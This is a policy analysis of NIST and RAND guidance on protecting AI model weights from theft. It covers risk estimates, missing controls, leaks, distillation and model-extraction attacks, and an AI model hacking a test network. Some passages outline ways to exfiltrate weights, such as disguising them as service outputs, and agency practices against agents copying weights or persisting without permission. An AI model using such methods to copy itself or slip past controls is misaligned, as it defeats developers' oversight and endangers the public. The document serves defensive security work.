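Suppose there is a 10% chance of this. The expected harm from a theft by the state rises from 5 units to 15, because 10% of 100 adds 10. The risk from the state triples from 1.5 to 4.5, and the total under current security rises from 2.5 to 5.5. Better security would then bring the total down to 1.75, a reduction of 3.75 units instead of 1.25. For the hacking model, the same 10% chance adds only 2 units to the 100 that the state could do by itself.

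Nobody knows how likely a model stolen by a state is to spread further. The state has a good reason to keep it secret, since sharing it would give away the advantage, but it might still hand a copy to an ally or to a group that fights on its behalf. States also lose secrets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, and cites press reports about secrets lost by the National Security Agency and a trove of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly.

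These cases make a probability of zero hard to defend, though they don't establish one of 10%. In the example, even a 5% chance doubles the risk from the state. The advice in D.3.1 is therefore safe only if the developer's threat assessment includes everyone who might steal the weights and everyone who might end up with them. A developer could read "sophisticated high-resource actors" to mean states that want biological weapons, decide that those states don't need its model, and spend less on security. That would be a mistake if a state stole the model for some other reason and then lost control of it.

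### How AISI estimates harm

Appendix E shows one way to estimate the marginal harm used in the formula. AISI takes the harm that a category of cyberattack already causes as a baseline, then estimates how much a model would increase it.

In AISI's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the average attacker's operating time. An attack that used to take ten hours now takes eight, so the attacker can carry out five attacks in 40 hours instead of four. If each attack does as much damage as before, total harm rises by 25%, and that increase is the model's misuse risk. If this type of attack previously cost victims $1 billion a year, the misuse risk would be $250 million a year.

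Harm rises faster than the time saved. By the same arithmetic, a model that automated half the work would double the number of attacks, and one that automated 80% would multiply it by five. If a developer's models improve steadily at hacking, the potential harm from a theft could therefore rise steeply.

AISI cautions that real attacks will not follow this arithmetic exactly, because it assumes perfect efficiency. The effect may be smaller if the additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks draw in more attackers. A model can also make each attack more likely to succeed, or enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. For rare disasters, such as a major attack on infrastructure, AISI suggests multiplying the disaster's impact by the increase in its likelihood, using estimates from several independent experts or studies of past attacks.

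The baseline is uncertain too. AISI recommends including the cost of defenses and indirect losses such as lost revenue, but acknowledges that some harms, including harm to national security, are hard to express in dollars.

Appendix E does not account for what happens to weights after they are stolen, which can matter more than who stole them. AISI's example assumes that the average attacker can use the model, but a thief who keeps the weights can automate only its own work. If a gang causes 2% of the $1 billion in annual losses, or $20 million, the model would add $5 million a year. If the gang posted the weights online and every attacker used them, the model would add $250 million, or 50 times as much.

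### The case for scaling to risk

Cost is a strong argument for NIST's approach. RAND found that each security level takes significantly more money and effort than the one below it. To reach SL5, a developer would have to severely restrict how anyone uses the weights and rethink how it builds data centers, and some of this could take years. It would make no sense to require that of the furniture firm with its image generator.

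A developer of a dangerous model also benefits from this flexibility. After the security improvement in the example, criminals account for 1 of the 1.25 units of risk that remain for the biology model, so further work to keep out the state could remove at most 0.25. The developer would do better to look for ways criminals might get in, such as bribing an employee.

Besides securing the weights, a developer can reduce the risk from theft by removing data on viruses and toxins before training, which makes the model less useful to a thief. A risk estimate accounts for this, unlike a fixed security level. The removal should lower the estimate only modestly, however, because AISI warns that a thief with the weights could train the model on the missing material.

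A risk-based approach also lets a developer relax some controls as public models approach the capability of its own. A company that had instead promised to withstand intelligence services would have to keep paying for protection that no longer did the public much good.

RAND acknowledged a related weakness in its own approach. A company following an overly prescriptive framework can focus on a predefined list of requirements instead of its particular needs. RAND therefore wanted its levels to inform security teams' decisions rather than replace them.

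### The case for naming the attacker

The main weakness of the risk-based approach is that outsiders cannot check the numbers. Suppose the hacking developer lowers its estimate of the chance that the state will attempt a theft from 50% to 10%. Its estimated risk falls from 30.2 to 6.2, although its security has not changed. The 10% estimate might be right, but nobody outside the state's intelligence service knows, and a company with a product to launch has a reason to prefer the lower number.

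The state's chance of success is also hard to estimate. RAND found that experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about OC4 and OC5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer could therefore find an expert to support either a 5% or a 95% chance of success, which would give the hacking model a total risk of 2.7 or 47.7.

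RAND also gave reasons to think that estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on public attacks would leave these out. A developer that commits to withstanding a class of attacker doesn't need to know how often such attacks happen, but it still has to judge whether its defenses would work.

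RAND's other argument is that a company's mistake can harm people outside the company. General frameworks, including NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from predefined levels and now guide each organization to set its own requirements. RAND thought this reasonable where a company is mainly risking its own money. But it warned that companies can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what they need, which is a problem when the consequences fall on society. This clearly applies to model weights, since most victims of a stolen hacking model would have had no say in how its developer protected it.

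A shared scale makes it easier to compare companies. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not attackers with greater resources. Readers may doubt that rating, but they can tell what it means. If every company instead said that its security was proportionate to its risk, readers could not tell which one was better protected.

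Naming an attacker also gives testers a specific threat to simulate. A company can hire a team with about the skills and budget of a criminal group and see whether it can steal the weights. This works less well for states, because no consulting firm can reproduce a top-priority operation by a major intelligence service. A claim to have reached SL3 is therefore much easier to test than a claim to have reached SL5, and the hardest cases still depend on expert judgment.

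The top two levels, OC4 and OC5, differ partly in how much a state wants the weights. To choose between them, a developer has to guess whether its model would be a top priority for a foreign government, which brings back much of the uncertainty in P(attempt).

### What a fixed rule would look like

The two approaches work best together. A developer can use a model's risk to decide which class of attacker it must withstand, then judge whether its security is good enough against that class. RAND observed in 2024 that several AI companies already had voluntary policies like this, which set security according to a model's capabilities and often defined security levels by the attackers a model should be safe from.

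The obvious place for such a rule in the second draft of AI 800-1 is the plan under Practice 2.1 that matches dangerous capabilities to mitigations. The developer of the hacking model could state in that plan that once the model can exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, its weights must be protected against OC4 attackers before training continues. AISI left developers to write these entries themselves.

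A fixed rule that NIST wrote for everyone would overprotect some models and underprotect others, and NIST would have to revise it as public models improved and attackers learned new methods. It could also push a small developer to abandon a model that posed little danger. But a company could not avoid the rule by deciding that a foreign intelligence service was probably not interested. The argument for a fixed rule is therefore strongest for the few models that could do the most harm if stolen, because misjudging the threat to them would harm the public most.

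## Would a developer who followed the guidance stop a capable thief?

A developer who followed the guidance would probably stop amateurs and many criminals, but not a determined intelligence service. A developer who adopted every item on weights in SP 800-218A and AI 800-1, including the optional ones, would have several of the controls that RAND lists against criminal groups and dishonest employees, but would lack most of those it lists against states. That developer might also never have run a background check on the engineers who handle the model.

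### NIST's controls beside RAND's

RAND lists compliance with the SSDF as one of about 40 measures that a developer adds at SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic attacks by professionals. But RAND wrote its list before NIST finished SP 800-218A, which goes further than the SSDF on weights, so it is fairer to compare the controls one by one.

| Control | In the two NIST documents | RAND's level |
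|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Recommended | SL1 |
| Encryption of stored weights | An example of an extra control | SL1, with stronger encryption at SL2 |
| Monitoring of access to weights | Recommended for closed models | SL1 (a log), SL3 (automatic detection of odd behavior) |
| Attempts by hired testers to break in | To consider, "when relevant" | SL2, with an elite outside team at SL3 |
| Indirect access only | Recommended | SL3 |
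| Multi-party authorization | An example of an extra control | SL3 |
| Isolated network | An example of an extra control | SL3 (one option), SL5 (all copies not serving customers) |
| Limits on outgoing data | Recommended in general terms | SL3 (one option), SL4 (built into hardware) |
| Physical security | To plan for, "when appropriate" | SL1, stricter at each level |
| Checks on hardware suppliers | Not in the advice on weights | SL3, stricter at SL4 and SL5 |
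| Background checks on staff | Not in the advice on weights | SL3 |
| Confidential computing | Not in the advice on weights | SL4 |

NIST's advice does not match any single one of RAND's levels. Its recommendation to allow only indirect access to weights belongs at SL3 and would be demanding for many AI companies. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights, so a developer would have to replace or restrict it. But encryption is part of RAND's lowest level, and NIST mentions it only as an example of an extra control. A developer could follow the profile's AI-specific advice on weights, decide that its risk did not justify encryption, and fall short of SL1.

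RAND is also more specific about controls that appear on both lists. NIST recommends least privilege but sets no limit on how many people can have access. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what they can take out, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

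This unevenness would help a thief. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because each kind can be a separate route to the weights. For example, a company with excellent access controls could still have its weights stolen from an unlocked server room.

### What NIST leaves out

Neither SP 800-218A nor Objective 3 of AI 800-1 mentions confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in memory while the processor works on them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the next big step in protecting weights. In mid-2024, however, RAND did not consider it ready for production on AI chips, and the versions then available did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. NIST may have left it out for that reason. RAND also set conditions that a developer could fail to meet even with the right chips. The decryption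 key must be created inside the protected part of the chip and stay there, and that part may run only audited code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

Neither the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) nor Booth and colleagues set a limit on outgoing data, but RAND suggested figures. One of its options at SL3 is a secure environment from which all users together can take out data totaling less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

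If a model's fifty billion weights are stored in 100 gigabytes, a limit of 1% a year lets out one gigabyte a year, and a full copy would take a century. A thief could compress the weights first, because models still work reasonably well with four bits per weight instead of 16. The compressed copy would be 25 gigabytes and take 25 years. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will find further savings and to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the time to ten years. At SL4, RAND allows about 5% a year, so the same three thefts would take 20, five and two years. But the SL4 limit covers every connection and is built into the hardware, for example by using a cable that cannot carry data any faster, so an intruder who has taken over the software cannot remove it.

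Such limits are harder to apply to a popular service. If a million customers each receive ten kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out ten gigabytes daily. If a thousand isolated servers share that traffic equally, each sends about 3.7 gigabytes a year, which is within the 5% limit. But an intruder who controlled all thousand could disguise stolen weights as answers and collect the whole 100-gigabyte file in ten days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some called extremely useful and cheap and others thought were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both views seem partly right, since the limits suit a research copy much better than a busy public service.

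SP 800-218A covers the security of software, models and data that a developer gets from others, but it has no item on chips and servers. It refers readers to a separate NIST publication on supply chains. A compromised server is a serious threat because it may be able to read the weights once they are decrypted. RAND recommends that developers buy from reviewed suppliers at SL3 and audit the code on their hardware at SL4. At SL5, it recommends that they use only hardware they developed themselves or bought from an extremely reliable source.

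The profile also has no AI-specific advice on buildings. AISI asks developers to plan for physical security but describes no measures. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example), and routine searches for unauthorized devices. At SL4, it bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area.

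Staff vetting may be the most surprising omission, because both NIST documents contain controls against insiders. Those controls restrict what employees can do, and Booth and colleagues also recommend security training, but neither document advises a developer to vet the people it hires. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends training staff to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organizations. In almost 40% of the cases, somebody had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Reporting would therefore help in many cases, but a developer would still need technical controls for the rest.

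### The servers that answer customers

RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, public access through an API, and deployment at another organization that runs the model on its own premises. SP 800-218A covers the first two well, but deployment is outside its scope. A developer who relied on the profile alone might guard the training computers closely but leave the copies on the machines that serve customers less protected, and a sensible thief would target those copies.

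AI 800-1 fills part of this gap. AISI says protection against unauthorized access may be relevant at every stage of a model's life, so Objective 3 applies to customer-facing servers too. But none of the objective's nine recommendations is specific to those servers. For example, they do not cover how many copies of the weights a developer should keep in service or whether other companies' programs may run on the same machines.

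That last question is one for cloud companies, and AISI's note to providers of computing power is general. It sets no minimum that developers and providers could hold each other to, beyond keeping security in proportion to the misuse risk. They depend on each other because the provider usually doesn't know what the model can do, and the developer doesn't control the building. At SL3, RAND would not let a machine that holds weights be shared with other organizations, although sharing is common in cloud computing. At SL4, it wants the developer's hardware in at least a separate room, and suspects that standard cloud services could not meet its isolation requirements.

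A developer and a provider could therefore follow AI 800-1 in good faith and still keep a dangerous model on shared machines, if they judged this proportionate. The provider would probably have relied on the developer's word about the risk.

### What thieves have taken so far

Publicly known thefts have involved designs more often than weights. RAND cites press reports of two weight leaks. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

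In both leaks, people outside the company already had the weights and someone passed them on, so no break-in at the developer was needed. Most of the profile's controls would not have prevented this, because they apply to the developer's own systems. The Mistral leak happened in RAND's fifth setting, on-premises deployment, which is outside the profile's scope. It would be hard to call either leak a disaster, and Meta and Mistral both published the weights of other models on purpose, so the cases are better evidence of how weights leak than of how much harm follows.

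Designs and internal documents have been easier to steal than model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. According to press reports from July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

The best-documented insider case also involved designs. Over about a year starting in 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers to a personal account. He was working with technology companies in China at the time. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Although the files were not model weights, the case fits the threat that RAND places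 in OC3, and it shows that an employee with ordinary access can slowly take material from a company with a strong security team.

SP 800-218A covers designs under its general tasks on code and data rather than the task written for weights. AISI's definition of unauthorized access is broad enough to include designs.

Stolen designs can also stay valuable for longer than stolen weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned a year's worth of these improvements could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. They identified 44 ways to steal this knowledge, and the people they consulted considered human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, highly feasible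 for attackers at every level. Limits on outgoing data that work for a 100-gigabyte file do little to stop someone from passing on an idea they remember.

Official assessments support concern about theft by states, although most don't single out model weights. In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, US intelligence agencies accused China of stealing hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America. That total covers many industries, and the weights of a handful of large models would exceed it in size.

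Someone may have stolen the weights of a leading closed model without the public finding out, since a successful spy would keep quiet and the company might not know. In the cases that became public, people with legitimate access were more often the problem than advanced hacking, which suggests that developers should look first at defenses against insiders. Vetting people who have access is one of the things NIST's advice on weights leaves out.

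### Copying a model through its answers

A thief may not need the weights file. Carlini and colleagues carried out their 2024 extraction attack, which AISI cites, as ordinary customers of the models they studied.

Their result depends on the last step of a language model. By then, the model has reduced the text so far to an internal list of, say, 8,000 numbers. The last layer of weights turns these into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words or word pieces. Because all the scores come from the same 8,000 numbers, they follow a pattern. With enough sets of scores, the researchers could work out the length of the hidden list and then reconstruct the last layer, up to a mathematical transformation that they could not determine. This cost less than $20 for two older OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

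The method recovers only the last layer. With the figures above, that layer has 800 million weights, or 1.6% of a model with fifty billion. The theft was minor, but it disproved the assumption that a customer who sees only the model's answers learns nothing about its weights.

Distillation is a bigger practical concern. A developer collects many answers from one model and trains another to imitate them. The copy has different weights and usually performs worse, but it can gain much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost. Companies also legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions.

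In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from its models in this way, against its terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much any model learned from another's answers.

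Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed, so a limit on each account would do little. At SL3, RAND recommends that developers look for unusual patterns across all users, partly to catch an attack spread over many fictitious accounts. Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analyzing all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect possible security problems. This could serve the same purpose, but they do not mention distillation.

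Whether distillation is "unauthorized access" under the second draft of AI 800-1 depends on how the person copying the model got its answers. A customer with a genuine account who trains on the answers in breach of the terms of service fits AISI's footnote on unauthorized *use*, because the developer granted the access. Someone who opens accounts under false names, or from a country the developer does not serve, has a weaker claim to have been granted access.

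The glossary's broader definition could cover both, if the answers count as information obtained "without permission". But it applies only if the information helps recreate the model or capabilities "that may introduce misuse risk". That would include copying a model's skill at finding security holes, but not its style in business emails, however much money the developer lost.

Whether distillation counts as theft affects whether a developer may build a model, because of AISI's rule on models that depend on secrecy. Any company that sells a model's answers to the public gives copiers material to train on. If distillation counts, a company with a very dangerous model would have to show before training that it could prevent large-scale copying, or plan to keep the model from the public. Otherwise, distillation falls under AISI's advice on monitoring for misuse, which starts after release. AISI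 lists extraction among the attacks that Objective 3 should address but does not list distillation, so the narrower reading is probably closer to what AISI intended. The broader reading is safer for a model with dangerous skills, because a good imitation could do about as much harm as the original if misused.

### When the attacker has an AI model

Estimates of who can steal weights depend on how scarce hacking skills are, and AI models are making those skills more widely available. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient by 2027.

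In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body separate from the American AISI, published results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Designers of earlier tests like this often planted weaknesses in them, but this network had been through a security review and had no intentional route in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute put the median cost at $168. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, also succeeded, but its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

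The task was easier than a real theft. No security team was watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. The results therefore do not show how often the model would get past alert defenders, or how well it would have done from outside. The target also was not an AI company that protected its weights with the controls NIST and RAND recommend. Even on this network, 12 successes out of 12 are statistically compatible with a true success rate of just under 80%.

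The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's conditions are fairly realistic for a thief, who could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. Stealing one strong hacking model could also make it easier to steal others.

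Other evidence suggests that the hardest targets are still out of reach for at least some of these models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on challenges rated "Easy", up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on "Hard" ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". Both did better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones, so the ratings only roughly indicate how difficult a challenge is for a model.

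Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

These results make RAND's attacker classes harder to apply, because an AI model mainly supplies skill and labor, which are only part of what separates the classes. A small criminal group with a strong model might attempt technical operations that used to require a much larger organization, but it still cannot tamper with a shipment of servers or place a spy in the company as a state can. A developer that planned for OC2 attackers should probably now expect some of them to hack at the level of OC3 or higher, but can keep roughly the same assumptions about bribery and burglary.

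Under AI 800-1, the arrival of a cheap and capable automated hacker should change the developer's estimates. It looks like the kind of increased risk that should prompt a developer to adjust or halt development. But without the periodic reviews in the first draft, a developer whose own systems had not changed might not think to reassess its estimates. In response to the December results, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

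Developers can use the same tools for defense. RAND's tests for SL4 include automated attempts to extract the weights, though few companies would have had the means to run good ones at the time. If a serious attempt on a company network costs a few hundred dollars, a developer can afford to run one after every major change to its systems. It would have to supervise the tests closely, since it would be directing a capable hacking program to look for the company's most valuable file.

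### Combining the guidance with other standards

NIST never meant the profile to do all of this. Booth and colleagues refer developers to the general SSDF and, for other kinds of risk, to broader NIST publications. AISI also points developers to the SP 800-53 catalog. On this view, it is unfair to criticize SP 800-218A for omitting guards and background checks, because they are outside its scope.

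The reply is right about coverage. SP 800-53 has families of controls for physical protection, personnel security and supply chain risk, so a developer who combined it with the profile could close three of the five gaps. SP 800-53 also covers systems in operation, which helps with the servers that answer customers. RAND's own SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Its SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard security baseline for cloud services, which draws its controls from SP 800-53.

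But RAND treats each of these as one item on a longer list. General standards do not include a yearly limit on outgoing data based on the size of a developer's model weights, or a method for keeping a model encrypted while thousands of people use it. SP 800-53 contains controls against the removal of data, but the current edition dates from 2020, before anyone sold access to models that could break into a company network on their own.

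The developer also faces a difficult choice among the catalog's more than a thousand controls and enhancements, since no organization is supposed to adopt them all. AISI only recommends that developers "consider" adopting government guidance. A company with an experienced security team could build a strong program from these documents, but another could select the controls it already had, cite the same publications, and omit staff screening because nobody had told it that screening was essential for protecting weights.

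The combination could be enough to stop criminals and a developer's own employees if someone chose the controls with those thieves in mind and tested them. It would not be enough against the most capable states, because some of the technology RAND lists for SL5 did not exist in 2024, and a developer could not find it in any NIST catalog.

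## Which NIST documents apply to weight security since the order behind these two was revoked?

NIST has withdrawn neither document since the order was revoked. SP 800-218A is still final guidance on secure AI development, unchanged since July 2024, and AI 800-1 is still a draft. NIST has since started several projects relevant to weight security, but the one that would turn the two documents' advice into specific controls for AI developers is still only planned. Developers who want finished NIST guidance can therefore use SP 800-218A, the general SSDF and the SP 800-53 catalog.

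### What the revocation did

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, he canceled its instructions to federal agencies but did not withdraw the publications they had already issued under it. NIST had approved SP 800-218A six months earlier and had written it under an information security statute, which only Congress can repeal. In March 2026 NIST still listed the profile as final, and in May its website still carried the July 2024 version by Booth and colleagues.

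AI 800-1 was more vulnerable to the revocation because it was still a draft, whose second version AISI had released only five days earlier. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) cites both the order and section 272 of title 15 of the US Code, which sets out NIST's functions, as authority for the guidelines. Section 272 remained in force, so NIST could still finish them, but the order no longer required it to.

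On February 4, 2025, two weeks after the revocation, NIST updated its web page on the draft and still invited comments until March 15. By then Trump had also signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review agencies' actions under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy. NIST kept both documents on its website after that review began.

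The revocation ended the section 4.2 duty to report to the government on the security of model weights. Neither NIST document replaces that duty, because both are voluntary.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

AISI, the body that wrote AI 800-1, has changed its name twice. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The new term covers the same ordinary AI systems as the old one.

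The center's job also changed with the first change of name. AISI had presented AI 800-1 as a set of practices for reducing risks to public safety and national security. SSTI, a group that follows science and technology policy, reported at the time that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and joint research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current duties, which also include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign models for backdoors. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

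NIST could still finish AI 800-1. The center's remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are the subjects of the second draft's two misuse appendices. The remit also includes guidelines that improve the security of AI systems, and these could cover weights. But most of it is about testing what models can do. Advice on when a company should hold off building a model is less suited to an office whose first duty is to be industry's contact. That may be one reason the draft has stalled, though this is a guess.

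### Where AI 800-1 stands

NIST still treats AI 800-1 as something to build on. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* listed the draft's misuse guidelines among the work a new project would complement. In January 2026, *COSAiS Use Cases* described the draft as a resource CAISI had published for AI developers. NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on October 20, 2026, still refers to "Draft NIST AI 800-1". NIST does not appear to have stated officially whether it will finish, replace or drop the document.

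Early in 2026 CAISI released a draft of a later document in the series, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, as the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported. NIST also lists AI 800-4, a survey of current practices and challenges in monitoring AI after deployment, but neither document is about protecting weights.

In November 2026 NIST published drafts in a new series, SP 2400. One of them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), updates NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and their mitigations. NIST now calls the taxonomy's previous series "historical". SP 800-218A refers developers to an earlier edition of the taxonomy for threat modeling, so NIST is actively revising one part of that document's supporting material. However, the taxonomy is meant to give the field a common language, and a developer would still have to decide how much security to put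 in place.

The other draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it. AI 800-1 depends on measuring uplift because it scales protection to marginal risk. Better measurements would help a developer estimate the harm a thief could do, but the developer would still need separate advice on preventing theft.

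### The center's work in 2026

At least one of the center's 2026 publications mentions the copying of weights, though it is about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rather than human thieves. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents, intended for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Under these practices, developers should find and restrict the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially "channels for creating copies of SI model weights". An intruder could use many of the same channels, so closing them also helps against theft. However, if an outsider tricks an agent into copying the weights, the three agencies consider the agent to have followed instructions, and the developer would have to treat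 the incident as a conventional security breach.

The center's agreements with companies are mostly about evaluation. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models for security and capability tests, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The tests can show how dangerous a model would be if stolen, but they do not set a standard for storing it.

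Outside testing can also create a new way to steal the weights if the testers need direct access to them. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study private data without copying it. Similar methods might let evaluators examine a model without holding its weights.

In 2026 the center assessed two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A developer working out a closed model's marginal risk could use these assessments as well as its own.

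Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework for the secure deployment of frontier models, the most capable ones. It also stated a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Weights are among an AI company's most valuable intellectual property, so the policy covers them. But it does not specify what a company should do, and because it concerns property, it gives no reason to guard a dangerous model more closely than one that is only valuable.

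### A new version of the SSDF

SP 800-218A supplements the SSDF, so a change to the SSDF could undermine the supplement's advice on weights. NIST is updating the SSDF under Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025 and which requires the update to include practices, controls and examples for developing and delivering software securely. Unlike AI 800-1, the SSDF therefore has a mandate from the current president.

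NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 (*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment*, 2025). In a presentation on the update, NIST listed two new practices. PO.6 has three tasks for continuously improving security processes, and PS.4 has four tasks for delivering reliable software updates, preferably under the customer's control. NIST also revised or added examples for 11 existing tasks and updated the references to SP 800-53 throughout.

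The only listed changes to PS.1, the practice that contains both weight tasks, involve those references. The general rule in PS.1.1 about who may access stored code therefore still supports the AI profile's advice on indirect access. PS.1.3, the task written for weights, exists only in SP 800-218A, so revising the SSDF cannot remove it. The new practices also do not reuse the number of any task that the profile added for AI.

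Two of the changes could indirectly improve the protection of weights. PO.6 applies to all the practices in the framework, so a developer who adopts it has a reason to keep revisiting the controls on its weights. The draft SSDF also has a new example for PW.1.1, the threat modeling task. But NIST added no examples under PS.1, so PS.1.3 still has none.

Once version 1.2 is final, its seven new tasks will have no AI-specific advice unless NIST also revises the profile. PS.4 may need such advice because a model update is often a whole new set of weights. A company that lets customers choose when to update has to keep the old versions running, which leaves it with more sets of weights to guard.

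NIST planned to publish the final version by March 31, 2026. In May, NIST's *Executive Order 14306* still listed the draft as available for comment. The delay makes little difference to weight security because the tasks that protect weights are the same in either version.

The same order required NIST to form a consortium to show how organizations can put the SSDF into practice. NIST has released a preliminary first volume of the resulting guide, SP 1800-44, that gives a high-level overview. NIST intends to publish detailed implementation guidelines later.

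### The AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, for AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was released as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and was open for comment until January 30, 2026. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defense, and defending against attackers who use AI. Weight protection falls under the first area, but the third is also relevant now that a model can break into a company network cheaply.

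The Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes, such as keeping stored data confidential, and each organization decides how to achieve them. The profile assigns priorities to these outcomes, much as SP 800-218A does for its tasks. The priorities are the same however dangerous the model or skilled the thief, so a developer of a very dangerous model has to adjust them itself.

### Grading a weights repository by impact

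SP 800-53 grades a system by the impact of a breach, not by misuse risk or the attacker's capability. The grades come from Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, which NIST published in 2004 for federal agencies. An agency considers how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability (people's ability to use it when they need it). The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic, for instance if people could die.

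A companion standard, FIPS 200, assigns the whole system the highest of the three grades it received. For each grade, NIST provides a starting set of controls, called a baseline. The low baseline has about 150 controls and enhancements, the moderate one almost 290 and the high one 370. Agencies have to use this method, and companies can use it too.

Suppose the company with the model that finds security holes keeps the weights in a separate repository. A thief could use the model to shut down hospitals, so the confidentiality impact is high. Tampering might cause serious but not deadly harm, so the integrity impact is moderate. If the repository were offline for a day, the staff would lose some time, so the availability impact is low. The repository gets the high baseline because the highest of the three grades is high.

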